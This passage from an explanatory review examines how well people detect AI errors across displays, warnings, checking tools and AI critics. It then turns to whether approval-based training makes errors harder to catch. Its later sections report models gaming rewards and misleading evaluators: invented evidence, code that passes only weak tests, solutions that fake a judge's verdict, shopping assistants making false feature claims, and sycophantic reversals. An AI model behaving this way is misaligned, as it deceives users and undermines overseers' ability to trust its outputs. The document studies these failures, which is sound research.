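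In a smaller experiment, 27 students solved puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing an explanation or a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the AI. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose after they saw the explanation. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with a student's first choice, the student's answer was right 34% of the time, both before and after the explanation.

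The contrast between the tasks doesn't prove that explanations work better for verbal problems than for visual ones. Different models produced the advice, and their explanations may have differed in quality. The probabilities were also often spread across several options for the visual puzzles, while GPT-5 frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong LSAT answer, and those probabilities were no use to students.

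#### How reliable is the LSAT result?

The LSAT result also conflicts with that of Bansal and colleagues, whose explanations made people less accurate on LSAT questions when the AI was wrong. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that earlier experiment, but students who saw them corrected somewhat more mistakes than students without explanations. The results might differ because Bansal and colleagues tested online workers instead of university students, or because their comparison group also saw the AI's confidence.

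Each group had 20 students, and nobody tested their ability beforehand, so one group could have included stronger students by chance. Everyone also saw the same four wrong answers, so the result could depend on how convincing those four explanations were. The paper prints identical test statistics for the correction rate and for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error in at least one. Still, a gap of 20 percentage points is larger than chance alone would usually produce with 80 judgements in each group. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can help people catch errors, but someone should repeat it with more questions before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

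### Which flaws do readers notice?

Some bad reasoning steps are easier to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one AI judgement each, with its reasoning, about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or contained one kind of planted flaw. Workers then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

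| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Key step left out | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 1.4 |

These rates measure how often workers noticed flawed reasoning, not wrong verdicts, since a flawed argument can still reach the correct verdict. Workers were much worse at noticing a missing step than a contradiction or something made up, just as the Accenture participants overlooked most omissions in unmarked drafts. Some workers may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, or may not have counted a gap as an error.

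Missing steps could be the most important weakness in practice. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify reasoning by six models on similar scenarios, and missing steps were the most common flaw. Workers who overlooked a flaw agreed with the verdict about as much as workers who read sound reasoning.

Confident wording seemed to make workers less critical. They reported errors in 47% of reasoning with its original wording and in 41% when the researchers had added phrases such as "without doubt". These figures appear to include the sound reasoning, because they are close to the average for all four rows of the table and well below the average for the three flawed kinds. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, and workers may have become less inclined to report any error. Workers' trust in the AI hardly changed with its tone.

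#### Contradictions and length

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the length of an AI's response affects how well people judge it. Twenty-four professionals judged 15 responses, each 42 to 150 words long, to questions from a critical-thinking test. In seven of the responses, the researchers left the reasoning intact but planted an error in the conclusion, so that it no longer followed.

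| Length of response | Wrong responses rejected (95% interval) | Right responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length responses may give readers enough to engage with without overwhelming them. The evidence is weak. They sorted existing responses by length instead of writing short, medium and long versions of the same response. Only seven responses were wrong, an average of two or three per length, so the middle group may have happened to contain the most obvious errors.

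There is stronger evidence that people often accepted a conclusion that didn't match the reasoning just above it, as most of Kim and colleagues' participants also did. Some of the professionals noticed, and one said the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end". Park and colleagues' workers caught more contradictions, perhaps because the researchers asked them specifically about errors in the reasoning. People who want only the answer may read the conclusion and skim the rest.

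### Displays that separate the steps

If readers skim long reasoning, a clearer layout might help them find the wrong step. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing 125 university students solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read the solution as plain text. The others saw the same steps in an interactive display that summarised the problem, gave each quantity its own colour and let readers move through the solution at their own pace. The steps appeared as highlighted text, lines of simple code or a diagram with arrows between the quantities.

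| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have judged 90% correctly, more than any of the groups did. Students with plain text rejected between 71% and 82% of the wrong solutions, and those with the diagram rejected between 84% and 95%, depending on how they judged the one right solution. The diagram thus helped students catch more wrong solutions, but the experiment hardly measures whether it also made them reject more right ones.

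The increase in how often readers identified the faulty step is better evidence, because they couldn't find that step just by being suspicious of everything. The time savings are less certain. None of the differences between individual displays was statistically significant, and the paper gives the same test statistic for time as for the other two measures. The experiment also can't show which feature helped, because each interactive display combined several.

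The task also favoured readers because the students could easily do the arithmetic themselves and the instructions told them to look for a faulty step. A diagram of a legal argument or a medical diagnosis would still leave readers to judge whether each step was true.

More structure doesn't always help. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of organising GPT-5's reasoning on mathematics, factual and logic problems. Fifty people looked for errors in a mixture of sound reasoning and reasoning with one planted error. These are the results for four of the formats:

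| Format | Sound reasoning wrongly flagged | Planted error located | People who liked it best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

Plain steps did best on both measures, though the differences in false alarms are small in absolute terms. Each format received only about 50 judgements, roughly half of them on sound reasoning, so 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent about two and five false alarms. The differences in locating errors are larger, with people finding nearly all of the planted errors in plain steps but only a little over half when the reasoning began with a plan or a template.

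This result conflicts less with Zhou and colleagues' than it may seem to, because they kept the reasoning the same and changed how it looked, while Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, which changed the reasoning itself. A plan adds text that a reader has to compare with the steps that follow, whereas a diagram can make existing steps easier to trace. Lim and colleagues' plain steps were also short, and the solutions averaged about four steps. A reasoning trace that runs for pages would be much harder to check.

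People's preferences were a poor guide to which format worked. Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation (16 of 50), although it produced the most false alarms. Only six chose plain steps.

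## Do warnings, suggested checks and AI critics help?

Besides adding citations, confidence statements and displayed reasoning to an answer, designers can try to change how people treat it. The options range from a standing warning that AI makes mistakes, to pauses and checking tools, to a second AI that points out a particular flaw. More specific help should make checking easier, but it can also give readers one more AI judgement to accept.

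In the experiments that measured how often people caught AI mistakes, the simplest measures, warnings and designs that made people think first, raised the detection rate by roughly 8 to 16 percentage points. Two attempts to help people judge particular answers did not make them better at correcting the AI.

### General warnings

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a warning modelled on the one ChatGPT carried in 2023: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Each of 419 Americans rated the accuracy of 18 answers by GPT-3.5, an older model. Six answers were right, six contained a subtle error and six a glaring one. For example, the answers to a question about the sun's colour when seen from space were white (right), pale violet (subtle error) and neon green (glaring error). About half the participants saw the warning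 next to every answer.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle errors rejected | 25% | 32% |
| Glaring errors rejected | 48% | 57% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 8% |
| Discrimination (all errors) | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Response bias (all errors) | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Participants were unsure about roughly a fifth to a quarter of the answers, and the table doesn't count those as rejected. The warning helped people tell wrong answers from right ones and barely changed how readily they rejected answers in general. That is better than the imaginary warning label in the opening section, which only made the user more suspicious. Perhaps the warned participants read more carefully.

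However, the study asked everyone to rate accuracy, so even people without the warning were looking for errors. Two thirds of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had told the model to make up those errors. The warning also did not measurably change how often people "liked" or shared the wrong answers.

A second experiment had less consistent results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 online workers answered two LSAT questions and estimated how many beans were in each of two jars. They answered once, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some participants saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. The rates below cover only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, participants count as following the advice if their second estimate moved more than halfway towards it.

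| | Bad advice rejected | Good advice rejected | Discrimination | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, no reminder | 44% | 34% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| LSAT, reminder | 56% | 29% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Jars, no reminder | 39% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Jars, reminder | 47% | 26% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

On the LSAT questions, people with the reminder rejected more bad advice and slightly less good advice. On the jars, they rejected more of both and were no better at telling one from the other. Each LSAT rate rests on about 100 answers at most, and the improvement only just reached statistical significance, so the jars may be the better guide. (Highlighting the model's uncertain words made people reject more LSAT advice of both kinds.)

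Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether people get used to a warning. Bo and colleagues expect they would, and suggest a fixed reminder may work best for new or occasional users. A general warning also leaves people to decide what to check. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking, far more than anyone will look up.

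### Making people think first

A designer can make it harder for people to accept an answer without thinking, instead of telling them to be careful. Doctors have long used methods such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice before chatbots became common.

Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, commit to an answer before seeing it, or click a button to request it. These three designs worked about equally well, so the table combines them. The figures are for the first choice, the ingredient to remove.

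| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that encouraged thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | – | 36% | 52% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right choice when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right choice overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The third row, calculated from the other figures in the table, implies that the false rejection rate rose from about 28% to 33%, while discrimination rose from 0.2 to 0.5. People therefore became more sceptical and also better at telling bad suggestions from good ones. But they still corrected only about half as many of the AI's mistakes as people who had never seen its suggestion.

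The gain on wrong suggestions and the loss on right ones almost cancelled out. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, the designs that encouraged thinking would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. These designs would still make sense where accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Participants also found these designs more complex, and tended to give lower ratings to the designs with which they caught more mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues worry that the benefit goes mainly to people who enjoy mental effort. It did for the complete task, which required picking both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement. But the gains were similar for picking the ingredient to remove, rising from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy mental effort and from 9% to 26% for the rest.

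People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can still follow it when it is wrong. All the participants in the study by Bo and colleagues answered first, yet those without any added feature switched to the wrong LSAT advice 56% of the time. They may have had little confidence in their first answers, only 36% of which were right. They could also earn a bonus at each stage, which gave them a reason to hedge by trying a different answer the second time.

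### Tools for checking an answer

A checking tool also gives people a way to act on their doubts. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, the experiment on conversational chatbots mentioned earlier, also varied how people could verify answers. Each of the 477 participants sent one question to what they believed was a new health assistant and received false information, such as a suggestion that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants saw a small warning icon, a verification button they had to click, a button they could choose to click, or nothing.

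According to McVerry, nearly half of the people with the optional button used it, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which is another reason to doubt that a warning by itself has much effect. People who chose to click may already have been suspicious, but the compulsory button avoids that problem because everyone who saw it had to click. The study measured how credible people found the information, so it gives no detection rate. It also included no true answers, so it can't show whether the tool would have made people doubt those too.

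Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, did include true answers. They asked 560 people to each rate the accuracy of three right answers and six wrong ones. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to search for themselves and upload a screenshot of the results. Both groups with search results rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the first group did. Only the people who searched for themselves also rated the right answers as more accurate.

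Searching therefore seems to have helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, although the ratings don't measure how many errors people would have rejected. The researchers left out obscure questions, which probably helped, because a quick search could often settle the general ones they used. They also made the search compulsory. Most people never start one otherwise, but it would be hard to require in an ordinary product.

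### Teaching people where a model fails

A lesson about a model's weak points could help people decide which answers to check. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested such lessons on 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

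Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large. But no comparison group repeated the questions without a lesson, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions a second time. The lessons also made predictions worse on some subjects. Correct predictions rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied the lessons' descriptions to questions that didn't match them.

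Participants made these predictions without seeing the model's answers, so the study gives neither a detection rate nor a false rejection rate. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, similar lessons did not make people's final answers more accurate. Both results can be true because someone may know that a model is bad at a subject and still have no better answer of their own, like the workers in the census experiment who saw low confidence scores.

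Better models may also have fewer error patterns that users can be taught to recognize. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem on which a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 38% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. Teaching users about that one type would not warn them of the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors.

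### AI help with judging an answer

A model can help a person with the specific item they are judging, instead of giving general lessons. Shi and colleagues studied two kinds of help on a larger scale than any other work described here. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. People judged, for example, whether an AI was lying, whether a plan was safe or whether a statement about a culture was true.

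In the first method, Claude Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, and the person chose the final answer. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence in each, so that people would not simply pick the one with the highest confidence. In the second method, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions. It answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person, who could also edit Gemini's answers. Gemini then either split up any remaining problems again or combined the answers into a final one for the person to review.

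| Share of items judged correctly | Overall | When the model was wrong | When the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Subtasks shared with Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people with help were right much less often on the items the model got wrong. A human overseer is most useful on those items, because someone who is right mainly where the model is right adds little to its judgement.

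These figures are not detection rates. The people without help saw no AI answer, so their 36.7% is how often they were right on items that Sonnet gets wrong. Each result is also a vote of three people, and individuals may have done better or worse. "Wrong" refers to the answer each model gave when working alone, which may differ from what it suggested to a person.

Shi and colleagues call the comparison observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The drop is still consistent with the randomised experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which access to a faulty AI made people less accurate.

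Other details suggest how the help went wrong. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the lying task and 16% of the time on a task about emotional conversations. Picking at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time. Either the rationales for the wrong answers were more convincing, or people tend to share the model's misconceptions. In the second method, Gemini often left people little to do. On the questions about cultures, it filled in 96% of the smaller answers.

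The results for plans come closest to a detection rate. Without help, people recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans as unsafe. With help, they recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the method, and approved more of the safe ones. Both changes are consistent with people being more likely to approve any plan when they had help.

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. But the three candidates lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that called for web searches. The assistants couldn't search the web, but the models they were compared with could.

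### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Earlier research made AI help look more promising. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than unaided people or the model alone. They suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and found little sign of this on the questions that tested factual knowledge. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This suggests a simpler strategy, in which people answer what they know and accept the model's answer to everything else.

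The transcripts don't prove that people followed this strategy, since hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. On questions about long stories, the number of messages made no difference. Participants had no time to read these stories in full, and prior knowledge would not have helped them.

The strategy can look like good oversight when the model is often wrong. Suppose someone feels sure of the answer to 40% of the questions and is right about 95% of those, while the model is right 65% of the time on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. By answering the familiar questions and deferring to the model on the rest, this person gets 77% right, 12 percentage points more than the model alone. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the same strategy gives 97%, slightly less than accepting all the model's answers.

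In both cases, the person corrects 38% of the model's mistakes, all of them on familiar questions. In practice, this share would probably fall as models improve and their remaining mistakes become harder to recognise. A higher joint score for a person and an AI is therefore weak evidence that the person can judge the AI's arguments.

### AI critics that point to a flaw

A critic is a model that looks for faults in a piece of work and describes them. It gives the reader a specific claim to check, such as that a control group is missing or a line of code is faulty, instead of a general reason for doubt. OpenAI trained one critic, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of an early result, individual people performed better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than CriticGPT alone.

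Much of the recent evidence on AI critics comes from scientific peer review. *PRISM* (2026), a comparison of AI reviewers, measured what share of a pooled list of flaws each one found. The most thorough system found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for individual human reviews. But papers usually have more than one reviewer, and three human reviewers who each independently found 31% would together find 67%.

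The same system invented at least 3.6% of the flaws it reported, and another AI reviewer invented at least 16.2%. The true rates may be higher, because the verification step let many vague criticisms stand. In *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), models given only a paper's text sometimes invented detailed criticisms of its figures and stated them confidently.

Other criticisms are real and useful. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One wrote of an AI's comment, "This is a good point that was missed by the human reviewers."

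These rates of invented flaws can't be applied to everyday answers. Nearly every scientific paper has some flaw, so a critic that looks for one will usually find it, but most chatbot answers are right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a critic finds the flaw in 64% of those but invents one in 10% of the right answers. It would then report 32 real flaws and 95 invented ones, so three quarters of its criticisms would be false. The critic would still be useful if people could quickly tell real flaws from invented ones. Otherwise, it would lead them to reject many right answers.

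None of the peer-review studies measured how critiques change people's detection and false rejection rates. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference submission, then rated the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have led the four to a shared view, which would make them less likely to notice anything it had missed, but four ratings of one paper are too few to be sure.

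### Checks suggested with an answer

An answer could also suggest a quick check specific to its content, such as a sum to redo or a figure to look up. There seems to be no experiment comparing how often people catch mistakes with and without such a check. The U-Lens tool suggested how to check each doubtful passage, but Mei and colleagues changed several other things at the same time.

The closest test is the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues. They asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing its answers were right most of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate that answer.

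The suggestions didn't help. People who had them gave correct final answers 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who did their own research. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than someone who accepted all its answers. In an early wave of the experiment, the group with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse.

In both groups, looking for evidence often made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant explained that nothing they had found "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". They treated finding no contradiction as support, although they might not have recognised a contradiction in surgery or Lojban if they had seen one. This may be why searching helped in the experiment on general questions but not here.

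Many of the suggested research questions were also unhelpful. For each of GPT-4's 12 wrong answers, an expert judged which of the six questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth. On average, only 39% would. Even among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% would. Many would have taken a long time to answer, whereas a simple sum is quick to do.

Bo and colleagues did give some participants a sum to do, but it didn't test whether the model's answer was right. They removed the last step of GPT-4o's estimate of the beans, so people had to finish the calculation to learn what the advice was. These participants rejected 55% of the bad advice, up from 39%, but also 55% of the good advice, up from 20%, so their discrimination fell to zero. Many probably decided that working out the advice wasn't worth the effort.

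A real check could take much less time than research. With the figures used earlier, a ten-second sum that exposes half of all errors is worth doing even if only one answer in 240 is wrong. But a check's value depends on how likely it is to expose a wrong answer. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the check exposes four in five errors, an answer that passes has about a 2% chance of being wrong. If it exposes only one in five, the chance is still about 8%, and a reader who takes the pass as proof is worse off than one who didn't check.

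For example, the chatbot claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Readers who followed a suggestion to divide 213 million by 430 million would see in seconds that the share is about half, but those who followed a suggestion to look up Brazil's population would find that 213 million is correct, which would make the wrong answer look sound.

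## Does training on human approval make mistakes harder to catch?

It can, especially when raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. AI companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, and another model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The company then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters usually miss a certain kind of mistake, this training rewards answers with that mistake almost as much as right answers.

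### Why undetected errors earn rewards

People can misjudge whether an answer is correct, and the reward model can predict their ratings wrongly. Training uses only the reward model's score, which reflects both the raters' blind spots and the reward model's own errors.

The detection rate H and the false rejection rate F show what this does to a model's incentives. If a model gets a share a of its answers right, raters approve

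a × (1 − F) + (1 − a) × (1 − H)

of its answers. Suppose that half of the answers are right, and that raters detect 60% of the wrong ones and falsely reject 20% of the right ones. They then approve 60% of all answers. If the model's accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, approval rises by 4 points. If the model's mistakes instead become more convincing, so that raters detect 10 points fewer of them, approval rises by 5 points.

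If raters approve a fraction H of correct answers and a fraction F of wrong ones, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds H − F points of approval. When raters can't tell right from wrong, H equals F, and the model gains no approval by being right more often.

Raters also miss some kinds of error more than others. In Park and colleagues' study, for example, workers noticed contradictions much more often than missing steps, so training on their judgements would discourage contradictions more.

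Developers can miss the problem when a reward model's scores are rising. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate test with half of the ratings corrupted, picking outputs with the reward model worked no better than picking at random, yet the reward model's scores kept rising.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

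In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes real people miss more errors. They used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered two-option questions about long texts and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

For the reading questions, they trained the model with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and the other on users' comparisons of chatbots from the public site Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its task. They chose this rule because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

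Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | All judgements that were mistaken |
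|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The detection rate fell by about 24 percentage points on both sets of reading answers and by 18 points on programs. The last column suggests that evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to accept them. About half of the reading answers were right, so if evaluators had simply accepted more answers of both kinds, they would have made roughly as many new correct judgements as new mistakes. The evaluators weren't trying less hard. They used the full three minutes on reading answers both before and after the model was trained, and spent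 slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and picked out passages that seemed to support its answer. It also contradicted itself less. Before training, one evaluator had rejected its argument for supporting both options. Readers in the experiment by Si and colleagues often relied on such contradictions to overrule ChatGPT, so training may remove one of the best clues people have that an answer is wrong.

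The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One passed four such tests but only 27% of the full set. The programs also became more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so errors were harder to find by reading the code.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger increase.

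### A dispute over missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The training software cut each story so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it. H was therefore close to F, and accuracy added almost nothing to the reward.

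Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena ratings. With the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell. They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and increases in reward no longer came with decreases in accuracy.

When the researchers removed the text again and kept the rest of the newer set-up, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, although they suggest it does. The change of model or the added reasoning must have mattered too.

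*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long inputs is common and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters can't read a long text for every answer. An appendix to their paper lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but the paper presents the training as a standard procedure and doesn't discuss how much those inputs leave out.

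The reply reasonably defends using hurried raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model. A company would normally avoid both problems. The reading results therefore show how persuasive a model can become when its training can't reward accuracy, but they are weak evidence of how much this happens in ordinary training.

The programming result has held up better. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Still, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They didn't repeat any of the human evaluations.

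### Satisfied customers who later regret their purchase

Sometimes raters can't check an answer because its consequences come later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants to recommend products whose features the customer couldn't see. A larger AI model played the customer during training. One assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had seen how the purchase turned out.

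In a study with 200 people, an assistant trained on immediate approval and another assistant received nearly the same immediate rating, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The study measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product, and 64% did so with the first assistant, compared with 23% with the second.

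In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), researchers measured how often such an assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted:

| What the assistant's information showed | Before approval training | After approval training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

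Before training, the assistant was about seven times as likely to make this claim about a product that had the feature as about one that lacked it. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so customers could learn very little from the claim. Separate multiple-choice questions suggested that the assistant's internal estimates had changed less than its statements, so it seems to have stopped reporting information it still had.

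These were small models, and their training penalized false claims only if the customer could detect them. Commercial training usually combines several rewards, so its effects may be much weaker.

### Newer models and AI judges

Companies increasingly replace human raters with AI judges, which are cheaper and faster. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. The judge's approval kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Partway through training, nearly all the model's solutions contained text written as if by the judge or another participant, such as a comment that the judge was convinced.

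The judge became less able to tell right solutions from wrong ones during training, although the researchers never changed it. This is good evidence that the incentive problem also affects newer models, but weaker evidence about people, because a human reader would probably find it odd for a solution to include its own verdict.

The researchers reduced the problem by training the model to criticise solutions as well as write them. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked about two points higher and didn't collapse. But the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, because in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

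Wrong answers that fool one judge can also fool others. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on its own approval of its answers to school mathematics problems. The model had to answer without showing its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The share of wrong answers it detected fell from 35% to 9%, and H − F, the gain in approval from being right, fell from 31 percentage points to 6.

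Judges from two other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Even a panel that approved an answer only when all three judges agreed accepted 55% of the wrong ones, up from 44%. When the model could reason before answering, it was right 76% to 88% of the time. That left fewer wrong answers for judges to approve, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points.

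Zhou found that the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, instead of 71.9%, when it had to commit to its own answer first. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems itself. Many people ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so committing to one first would help them much less.

### Chatbots that give in to objections

Users sometimes check an answer by telling the chatbot that they doubt it. This check is useless if the model changes its answer whether or not the original was right. Researchers often blame training on human approval for this behaviour, because raters tend to prefer agreeable responses.

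*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text largely kept a right answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training abandoned right answers more often, even those that had learned to imitate example answers but had not yet been trained on preferences. Approval training therefore can't be the only cause, although the example answers might have come from models trained on approval.

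When the objection named another answer, most of the models with further training gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. A user who gets a chatbot to back down therefore learns little about whether its original answer was wrong.

### Training with automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can replace the rater by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. If the program checks correctness exactly, a convincing mistake gets no reward. Zhou found that approval of wrong answers didn't rise with such a reward, and Kenton and colleagues' model reached 77.3% accuracy, higher than with any AI judge. However, the model's reward dropped more between training problems and new ones than it did with an AI judge, and the researchers don't yet understand why.

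Training on automatic checks can cause the same problem when the checks are incomplete. Wen and colleagues trained their programming model on an incomplete automatic check, not on human approval. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that were supposed to write custom code for graphics chips but passed the tests by calling ready-made functions instead.

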